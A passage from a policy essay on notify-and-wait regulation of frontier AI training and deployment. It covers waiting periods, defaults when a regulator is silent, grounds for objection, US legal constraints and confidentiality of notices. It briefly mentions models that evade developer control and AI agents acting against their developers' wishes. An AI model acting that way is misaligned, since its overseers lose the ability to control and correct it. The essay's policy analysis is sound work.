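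The wait would also become a greater burden for a company that wants to use its newest model in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires making researchers roughly ten times as productive. Cotra argues that better algorithms are only one source of progress, that researchers' work is only one input into finding them, and that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a much smaller effect would give companies a strong reason to start using a model before the wait ends.

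Forecasters expect a waiting period to slow AI down fairly modestly. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait before using new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

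The delay can be longer than the wait, because the wait applies again to each new model, but it isn't much longer, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland's figures are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Delaying a single training run has even less effect. The same forecasters estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 30-day wait before the example run would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by no more than 2 to 3 days, and not at all if the developer filed while still installing its chips.

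These forecasts give little support for a long waiting period before training, but they don't count what officials might find during the wait. A review that uncovers a leaky test environment is worth having even if it delays frontier development by only an hour. Other rules, such as the nine-month limit on models used for AI research, are better suited to slowing AI down.

Better models may still need longer reviews. If a model can work unsupervised for 10 days, the testing stage in a 30-day period leaves time for only one complete trial. annawang expects problems that involve memory, very long tasks or many models working together to take longer to appear. Amodei's outline sets a wait of 60 to 90 days and would let a qualified agency extend it substantially. A notice law could give the regulator a narrower power to change the 30-day period within limits set by the legislature. The regulator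 should have to publish evidence that its tests need the extra time, so that it can't use the power just to make up for a shortage of staff.

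## Deciding what silence means and what an objection requires

When a regulator doesn't respond, the rules can either treat the developer as cleared ("deemed clearance") or make it keep waiting. Either approach will sometimes be wrong, so the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A developer can reasonably go ahead without a response if it is starting a training run that officials can still halt, but not if it is publishing a model's weights. The proof a regulator needs to object should also depend on the stakes, and a short stop should require much less proof than a long one.

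### Comparing the two mistakes

Deemed clearance fails when a dangerous run starts because nobody objected. A rule that requires an affirmative determination fails when a harmless run stands idle because nobody signed. Let p be the chance that a run is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous run goes ahead, and D the cost of holding up a harmless one. Permitting the run has an expected cost of pH, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Permission is the cheaper default when pH < (1 − p)D, or

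p < D/(D + H).

For the example run, let D be the $288 million cost of 30 idle days and suppose that a dangerous run would do $10 billion of harm. The threshold is then 288/10,288, or about 2.8%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | D | H | Silence should permit if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 idle days | $288 million | $10 billion | 2.8% |
| 90 idle days | $864 million | $10 billion | 8% |
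| A year of idle days | $3.5 billion | $10 billion | 26% |
| 30 days, with 90% of the chips' cost recovered through other work | $29 million | $10 billion | 0.3% |
| 30 idle days, less harm | $288 million | $1 billion | 22% |
| 30 idle days, much more harm | $288 million | $1 trillion | 0.03% |

Here p is the chance that a run officials left unanswered is dangerous, which depends on how well the officials work. Suppose 5% of all proposed runs are dangerous. If officials stop 80% of those in time and never stop a harmless one, about 1% of the unanswered runs are dangerous, and permission is the better default. If they stop only 30%, the share is about 3.6%, and waiting is better. Deemed clearance therefore suits an office that usually finishes its reviews.

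### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p. If one expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 10%, the average is about 5%, well above the threshold, even though the first expert would let the run start. Estimates of H vary even more, so anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the right estimate. The formula is better for showing why two people disagree than for deciding whether the run should start.

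It also treats harm as something that can be compensated afterwards, which makes little sense for a permanent loss of control over AI. But some harm can still be prevented after the run starts. If a power to halt the run would avert three quarters of the expected harm, H falls to $2.5 billion and the threshold rises to about 10%. A halt achieves almost nothing once a developer has published the weights.

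The default also changes how developers and officials behave. Under deemed clearance, a developer benefits when the office is short of staff, and may file a confusing notice in the hope that time runs out. If the developer needs a signature, it has a reason to want a well-staffed office. But the official then has a reason to put off signing, because the public would blame that official for a disaster and would hardly notice if a harmless run started a month late.

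### What European law does with silence

European countries have long experience with deciding what an authority's silence means. ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive model, in which it counts as approval. Most legal systems use both.

Article 13(4) of the EU Services Directive requires member states, subject to certain conditions, to treat an unanswered application to provide a service as granted, as de Graaf and Hoogstra explain in *Silence is Golden?*. In Italy, according to the European Commission, an architect who hears nothing by the statutory deadline may start work. But a state may choose a different default for an overriding reason of public interest, which can include public safety. The directive is therefore a better precedent for treating silence as approval of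 routine activities than of dangerous ones.

Eliantonio (2020), in *Silence of the EU Authorities*, explains that Article 265 of the EU's main treaty lets a court review whether an EU institution's inaction was lawful, without treating the silence as a yes or a no. American courts can similarly order an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed. Such a lawsuit would normally last much longer than a 30-day wait, so an AI law that relied on it would need to give the judge a deadline.

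### Mixed defaults

A legislature can also choose different defaults for different activities. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, contrast two kinds of permit. An agency writes a specific permit for one applicant after studying the facts of the case, but issues a general permit in advance for a broad category of activity.

General permits are attractive when there are many small activities to regulate. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, discusses them for small sources of carbon emissions such as individual cars, where specific permits would burden the economy and probably cause a backlash. An AI regulator could use something similar for routine model updates. It needs one much less for large training runs, because it can review 5 to 20 notices a year individually.

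| Default | If day 30 passes in silence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for the lower tier only | Smaller or familiar projects may start, and others keep waiting | Somebody may put a dangerous project in the lower tier |
| Automatic extension | The wait grows once, by a fixed number of days | The regulator gains time by being late |
| Provisional permission | The developer may start under standard conditions | The conditions may miss the real danger, as they did with GenX |
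| Escalation | A named senior official must sign a decision within a few days | The official may sign without reading, or not sign at all |

Automatic extension is the least attractive option, since it could cost the example developer another $288 million without anyone having to explain why. Escalation takes little effort and makes one person responsible, but the law still needs a final default in case that person does nothing.

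For the two notices proposed earlier, a sensible combination would be:

- **Training.** After 30 days of silence the run may start, and the developer's promises about security, containment and stopping become binding conditions. Officials keep the power to halt the run.
- **Internal deployment.** An unanswered notice goes to a named official on day 25. If that official does nothing by day 30, the developer may use the model in-house within the limits stated in its notice.
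- **Internal deployment after an extension.** Officials extended the review because something worried them, so p is higher. If the extended period also ends in silence, the developer may use the model for ordinary in-house work, but needs a signed decision before using it in AI research.
- **Publishing the weights.** The developer needs a signed decision, because no later order could undo the release. It may ask a court to set a deadline for that decision.

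### Four grounds for objecting

Even a well-chosen default achieves little if officials cannot meet the test for objecting. The table runs from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Ground | What the regulator must show | What the developer must show | Use early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient information | A specific gap that matters to the safety argument | The missing evidence, or why it cannot reasonably produce it | Often, from the first day |
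| May present a risk | A plausible route to serious harm | That its precautions block that route | Against almost any frontier run |
| Likely serious harm | That the harm is more likely than not | Nothing at first, though it can rebut the evidence | Rarely, mainly for obvious security failures |
| Imminent catastrophe, shown to a court | Evidence that persuades a judge that disaster is close | Nothing at first, though it can answer in court | Almost never |

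Before training, the most useful ground for an objection is insufficient information, for the reasons given in the discussion of evidence. Officials would have to withdraw an objection made on this ground once the developer supplied adequate evidence.

An objection standard as broad as "may present a risk" could turn the notice rule into a licensing requirement. A bipartisan bill in Congress, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". It could have the same problem if it considers only what a system can do, because a model can be capable of great harm and still be well contained. The law should therefore require officials to identify a danger that remains after the developer's precautions.

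"Likely" has the opposite problem. If it means more likely than not, it is far too demanding a standard for a 30-day stop. Officials would have to show that p is above 50%, and in the formula that threshold makes sense only when D equals H. With $10 billion at stake, a wrongful stop would cost that much only if it left the example developer's chips idle for more than 1,000 days.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the hardest test for an objection. Its thresholds for deaths and damage match California's, but the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a single federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45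 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (D above). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it (H).

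Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the approach by comparing it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that frontier AI could cause permanent losses, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz added that even workplace law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

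Mowshowitz's objection is convincing for the first few days of an emergency but less so for a long ban. A drafter could require stronger grounds for longer stops. Missing information would justify holding a project until the developer supplies it. A plausible remaining danger would justify conditions, or a stop of up to 30 days. A stop of many months would require likely serious harm. The formula supports this sliding scale, since the threshold rises from 2.8% for 30 idle days to 26% for a year. Someone who puts the possible harm at $1 trillion would still reject the scale, because even a year's stop would then be worthwhile when p is above 0.35%.

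### Who goes to court, and when

Merger officials must persuade a judge before they can block a deal, whereas the FDA's clinical holds take effect immediately. If an AI regulator also needed a court ruling to stop a 100-day training run, and the run continued during the 45 days the court took to rule, the example developer would add 7.8 × 10^26 operations, almost half the total.

It is better to let an objection take effect immediately and then review it quickly. An official who took no part in the decision could reconsider it within 5 days, and a court could rule within another 14 days. If the order was a mistake, those 19 idle days would cost the example developer about $182 million, which is a large but limited loss.

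Silence can also leave outsiders without a decision to challenge in court. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of an electricity auction in New England, so the prices took effect automatically. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that there was no agency decision for it to review. Congress later changed the energy law to allow such challenges. An AI law that treats silence as clearance should specify whether anyone besides the developer can go to court, and should require officials to record why they let the waiting period end.

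### The need for clear authority

American courts expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it decides questions of great economic or political importance. Under this "major questions doctrine", the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that a general phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let EPA push power companies from coal to other sources. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

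Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to approval rules for AI, and conclude that no existing agency has the power to impose them. Nine months later, Commerce used export controls to cut off Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) calls the legal basis plausible but says it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. These doubts make export law a poor basis for routine review.

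A clause requiring an agency to "oversee" frontier models would also be a poor legal basis for an objection. The statute should separately authorize the regulator to stop training, internal use and release, and specify the grounds for stopping each.

Courts also strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, so an objection should cite evidence, apply a published standard and explain the result. Publishing that standard takes time. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. These steps can total 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments, and complex rules can need 180 days for comment alone. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, set a shorter deadline, or write the first set of standards into the law itself.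 An objection to one developer's run is an individual order, so it would not have to go through this rulemaking process.

### Free speech

Some critics think any such rule would violate the First Amendment. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called an earlier AI bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *RTFB*).

Mark and Scher are less pessimistic, though they warn that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech. They think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. It probably does not protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to treat a licensing rule for release as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has four safeguards:

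1. clear standards for approval and refusal;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A notify-and-wait rule with a fixed period and a closed list of grounds for objection fits these safeguards fairly well. Objections based on missing information need some care because they make the developer produce evidence. Officials should have to justify their need for the missing item.

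The rule's content also matters. A requirement to secure the weights doesn't restrict the model's output, so a court would probably apply a more lenient test. A requirement to stop the model from explaining how to make a biological weapon restricts text because of its subject, so the government might have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think it could sometimes do so. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more persuaded by the danger of biological weapons than by that of loss of control.

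For published weights, these safeguards conflict with the error-cost argument, which favors making the developer wait because the harm is irreversible. *Freedman v. Maryland*, the 1965 film-censorship case behind some of the safeguards, required the censor either to license a film within a short fixed time or to go to court. If judges decided that weights are protected speech, a rule under which silence blocks publication would be hard to defend. The law could include a fallback for such a ruling, requiring the regulator either to seek a court order before the waiting period ends or to let the release proceed.

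### Rubber stamp or hidden licence?

A low number of objections would not prove that officials wave every notice through, as some critics will say they do. If 20 notices arrive each year and 5% deserve an objection, even perfect officials have a 36% chance of making no objections in a given year (0.95^20). Over five years the chance falls to about 0.6%, but that is a long time to wait for evidence. An auditor could find out sooner by hiding test notices with planted faults among the real ones.

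Loesel (2026) makes the opposite objection in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, citing China's filing system as a registration rule that became a licence. Loesel would keep testing voluntary, expecting any American review before release to expand in the same way. Officials might begin by asking about safeguards against hacking, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

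A deadline for objections and a closed list of grounds make it harder for officials to hold up a model because of the opinions in its output. They could not lawfully object for that reason, and most projects could proceed if they said nothing. But a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may wait for a reassuring letter even when the law lets it start. Official statistics would not show this delay unless the regulator also recorded when each developer began.

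The regulator should publish figures that could reveal either problem. The cutoffs below are rough suggestions:

| Figure | Sign of a rubber stamp | Sign of a hidden licence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices on which officials asked no question | More than half | |
| Planted faults that officials missed | More than a third | |
| Serious incidents involving a danger visible in the notice | Any | |
| Developers that were free to start but waited for a letter | | More than a quarter |
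| Median total wait before training, in calendar days | | More than 45 |
| Requests or conditions unrelated to a listed ground | | Any |

Both problems can occur at once if officials are lenient with some companies and harsh with others. The figures should therefore be broken down by company, although with only 5 to 10 frontier developers, differences between them could easily be due to chance. Written reasons for each objection, and for each decision to let a worrying project proceed, would give a court or an auditor better evidence of favoritism.

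## Protecting confidential information in notices

Written reasons and published figures help outsiders check a regulator, but they can also reveal what a developer is planning. This problem is worse for advance notice than for later reporting, because a report filed on release day describes a model that rivals can already try. If the example developer files 30 days before its 100-day run, a leaked notice would warn rivals at least 130 days before the finished model exists. Belfield expects companies to worry that competitors would change their own release plans in response. A foreign intelligence service would also learn from the leak which cluster to attack and when.

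The safest arrangement is probably to let the regulator see nearly everything immediately, keep the weights on the developer's premises, and publish most other information as it loses its value to rivals.

Some of the information is hard to hide. Belfield points out that satellite images often show a cluster's gas turbines or its connection to a nearby power plant. Other information can be worked out from a combination of facts. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips and the length of the run can calculate the compute figure, 1.7 × 10^27, so a drafter who wants to protect that figure also has to protect at least one of the others.

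### Claiming secrecy under the chemicals law

Confidential business information (CBI) is information in a filing that the company asks the regulator not to disclose because rivals could use it. Section 14 of TSCA, as printed in the U.S. Code, sets out what a company has to do to protect it. The company must make its claim when it files, and must state that:

1. it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
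2. no other federal law requires disclosure;
3. disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
4. others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

An authorized company official certifies that the statement is true. Under EPA's filing instructions, the company sends one copy with the secrets marked and another with them removed. If it doesn't follow the procedure, it can lose protection for those secrets.

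Many claims also need a written justification, or "substantiation". The regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile start by asking what specific harm disclosure would do to the company's competitive position. EPA (2023) made companies answer when they submit the information. But section 14 exempts much of what a rival would look for in a premanufacture notice:

| Information | Must the company justify secrecy? | When does protection end? |
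|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process, customers, exact volumes, specific uses | No | No fixed date |
| Chemical's identity before it first goes on sale | No | The exemption from justifying the claim ends at first sale |
| Chemical's identity after that | Yes | After 10 years, unless the company renews the claim |
| Health and safety studies of a notified chemical | Section 14 does not generally protect them | Does not apply |

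EPA generally has 90 days to review a claim. It has to review claims for specific chemical identities and at least 25% of the others, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the section. If it rejects a claim, it usually gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information, and the company can ask a federal court to stop the release. Anyone who had access to protected information and willfully discloses it without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

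A company can renew a 10-year claim any number of times, but it has to justify it again each time. The first claims under this rule expired in June 2026, as EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* had announced. Ten years would be far too long for AI. Under such a rule, a notice for GPT-4's training run could stay secret into the 2030s, even though the example run is already far larger than GPT-4's.

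Confidentiality also has safety exceptions. EPA must disclose confidential information if that is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. Doctors and emergency workers can get information they need to treat someone. An AI law could give similar access to the people who defend hospitals or power grids against hacking.

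### Safety studies and generic names

Section 14 treats health and safety studies differently because the people exposed to a chemical have a strong interest in the results. EPA may publish a study of any chemical that is on sale or that required a notice. It must still withhold details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions in a mixture.

This exception led to a long dispute, because a study of liver damage in rats is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which chemical the rats received. EPA adopted a policy of generally disclosing the chemical's identity along with the study. Duvall and Franz (2012), an industry lawyer and an official of the American Chemistry Council, argued that the policy contradicted the text and history of the Act. An AI law should specify whether a published test result must name the model.

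Test results for AI models resemble these studies, and the public should normally get them. The main difference is that an AI safety report can be dangerous to publish. If testers find a way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon, the public should learn that the safeguard failed but not how to get around it.

A company that keeps a chemical's identity secret must supply a generic name that EPA can publish. The name has to describe the chemical's structure as specifically as possible without revealing its identity. For example, 4-chloro-2-methylaniline might appear as "halogenated alkylaniline". A toxicologist would recognize a family with several known carcinogens, but a competitor could not tell which member it was. Generic names would work less well for AI because the United States has so few frontier developers that "a large general-purpose model from an American company"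 conceals very little.

Before 2016, companies claimed confidentiality almost routinely. GAO's 2005 audit reported that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential. EPA challenged only about 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. This shows that companies often claimed more than they were willing to defend, though most claims may still have been justified, since EPA presumably picked doubtful ones to challenge.

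Companies generally had to justify a confidentiality claim only when somebody requested the information. *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information* recounts that EPA proposed in 1994 to make companies justify claims at the start and to let claims expire, but industry strongly opposed the plan and EPA never finalized it. Congress adopted both ideas in 2016. Checks since then suggest that some of the secrecy was no longer needed. In 2021 EPA listed about 390 chemicals whose identities were due to become public because, for each chemical, at least one company that made or used it had not asked for secrecy.

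### Device summaries and merger filings

FDA can keep even the existence of a 510(k) secret during its review if the company has not yet revealed its plan to sell the device. The public can learn much more after clearance, because the company must either write a summary for publication, which names the predicate and describes the evidence of equivalence, or promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. FDA releases the summaries within 30 days of clearance. Outsiders can use records like these to trace a chain of predicates, as Ardaugh and colleagues did for the ASR XL hip.

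Merger filings are much more secret. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempts them from public-records requests, and the agencies may make them public only as part of a legal proceeding, though Congress can still obtain them. Two federal appeals courts ruled in 1985 that the FTC could not share the filings with state attorneys general. If an AI law copied these restrictions, a federal regulator might be unable to show a notice to California's emergency office or to Britain's AISI. The law should therefore list the governments that may see one.

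Near-total secrecy makes sense for mergers, because a leaked deal can move share prices and the companies usually announce it themselves. It would be harder to defend for AI, because a training notice that officials cleared would normally never reach a court, where much of the agencies' evidence becomes public when they challenge a merger. The device model seems a better fit, with secrecy during the wait and a public summary afterwards.

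### What US law lets an agency disclose

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had asked how much individual stores received from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most of a training notice would easily qualify. If Congress wants the public to see test results, it should say so in the AI law, as it has elsewhere for health and safety studies.

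Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A clause in the AI law could provide that authority.

The Constitution also limits disclosure. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to EPA. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses data after promising secrecy. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, because the company had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products. An AI law should therefore state its disclosure rules before developers submit any notices.

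Even that might not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. A developer could argue the same about training a model on its own chips.

### Who should see what, and when

| Information | Regulator | Other trusted readers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | When the developer files | Government testers, at the same time | When the waiting period ends, without dates or size |
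| Compute | Exact figure when the developer files | Government testers, if they need it to plan | A range at release, or a year after training if there is no release |
| Evaluation results | All of them, including failures, as they arrive | Outside evaluators; defenders, for flaws that affect them | Main results at release, or six months after internal deployment if that is earlier, without dangerous details |
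| Training methods | Whatever the safety argument depends on | Evaluators working on the premises | A general description at release |
| Weights | Access for testing before internal deployment | Contracted testers, on the premises | Only if the developer lawfully publishes them |

The fact that a training run is under way is probably the least sensitive item in a notice, since rivals already assume that a frontier developer is training its next model. Belfield argues that early public warning would help schools, universities and job centers prepare. Announcing only that a run is under way gives them some of that benefit without telling rivals when to expect a release.

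Evaluation results are the hardest information to classify as confidential or public. Competitors can learn from high scores what is achievable, but the public can also learn from those scores how the model could harm them. The six-month limit prevents a company from keeping results secret indefinitely by using a model in-house and never releasing it.

Security details need a separate rule because publishing them would help attackers. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and describe the specific measures only to trusted bodies such as its own government.

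Companies also describe their training data as commercially sensitive, though Belfield notes an allegation that some want to hide copyrighted material from potential plaintiffs. A justification requirement like the one in section 14 would help, because the risk of losing a lawsuit is different from the risk of losing business to a competitor. EPA has to review only a sample of most types of confidentiality claims, but an AI regulator receiving 10 to 40 notices a year could check every claim.

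### Confidentiality clauses in current AI rules

| Rule | Who decides what stays secret | Main protection for the developer | Main protection for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, for documents it publishes | It may redact trade secrets and security information | It must describe and justify redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the originals for five years |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The authorities, within EU law | Officials may request only what is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it | Exceptions for purposes such as inspections, public security and legal proceedings |
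| Executive Order 14409 | The two sides, under terms the order leaves open | Confidentiality, security and limits on use | None in this clause |

Under SB 53's redaction rule, readers can at least see that something is missing, but no official routinely compares the public version with the original. The reports that developers send to the state are also exempt from California's public-records law.

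Article 78 relies more on officials to protect the secrets they see. It also lets the EU share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable agreements, which would help if several governments reviewed a model at the same time. The deletion rule lowers the risk of a leak but could destroy evidence needed after an accident. A drafter could require the developer to keep a sealed copy for several years after the regulator deletes its own.

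The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, names insider risk along with confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. But it asks only for "appropriate" requirements and leaves the details to a framework that was still unpublished in October. That may satisfy a company negotiating over a single model, but a law that compels developers to hand over information should publicly set the terms for protecting it.

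### Handing over the weights or testing on site

The weights are the most valuable item because a thief who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Warner's S. 5061 would send them to the NSA, and the European Commission can already demand them. Every additional copy raises the risk of theft. If each organization holding a copy had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 2% with only the developer's copy and about 8% if three governments also had one (1 − 0.98^4).

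Those odds are invented, but outside reviewers do attract attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

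Testing on the developer's premises avoids the extra copy and can still be thorough. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators may need a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. A developer can provide all of these on its own machines.

On-site testing has weaknesses too. The developer might substitute a different model, although a hash of the weights would expose that. It might also watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. And the government can't safely run classified tests, such as the hacking benchmark under the executive order, on a computer the developer controls. One solution is a sealed machine in the developer's building. The developer loads the weights and the agency loads its tests, and neither can copy what the other loaded.

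A good rule would make on-site testing the default. The regulator could demand the weights only after explaining in writing which question it cannot answer on site. It would get one copy for a limited time, and only if its own security matched what it requires of the developer. That could be hard, since Belfield describes the highest of RAND's five security levels as difficult even for AI companies to reach.

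### When redactions weaken public checks

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest example of what outsiders lose through secrecy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers. METR used this material to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

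METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where a second opinion would be most useful.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained in October that the company won't publish commercially sensitive information about compute and training, and instead gives evaluators deep access so that they can report evidence and conclusions. Publishing evidence of which methods speed up AI research could intensify the race that Anthropic wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive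 explains a particular redaction.

Companies don't always redact heavily. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study was probably more sensitive because it examined how quickly one company's research was advancing, and why.

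A shortened public version can also give readers a different impression from the private one. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. A regulator that holds both versions should check that the public one supports the same conclusion.

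Another reason to publish evidence, according to Cotra, is that it lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could hire friendly evaluators and few people would notice. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Secrecy can therefore slow the spread of safety methods as well as dangerous ones.

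The dispute has reached the British Parliament, where the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day under the same title that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

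Byrne's distinction is sound, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. US law already applies it to chemicals, since an authorized congressional committee can obtain protected information by asking in writing. No such rule covers a voluntary METR study, so *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A notice law could provide routine access instead. Named committees would read the full file in a secure room. The regulator would rule on disputed redactions within 30 days, and the developer would have time to go to court before anything became public.
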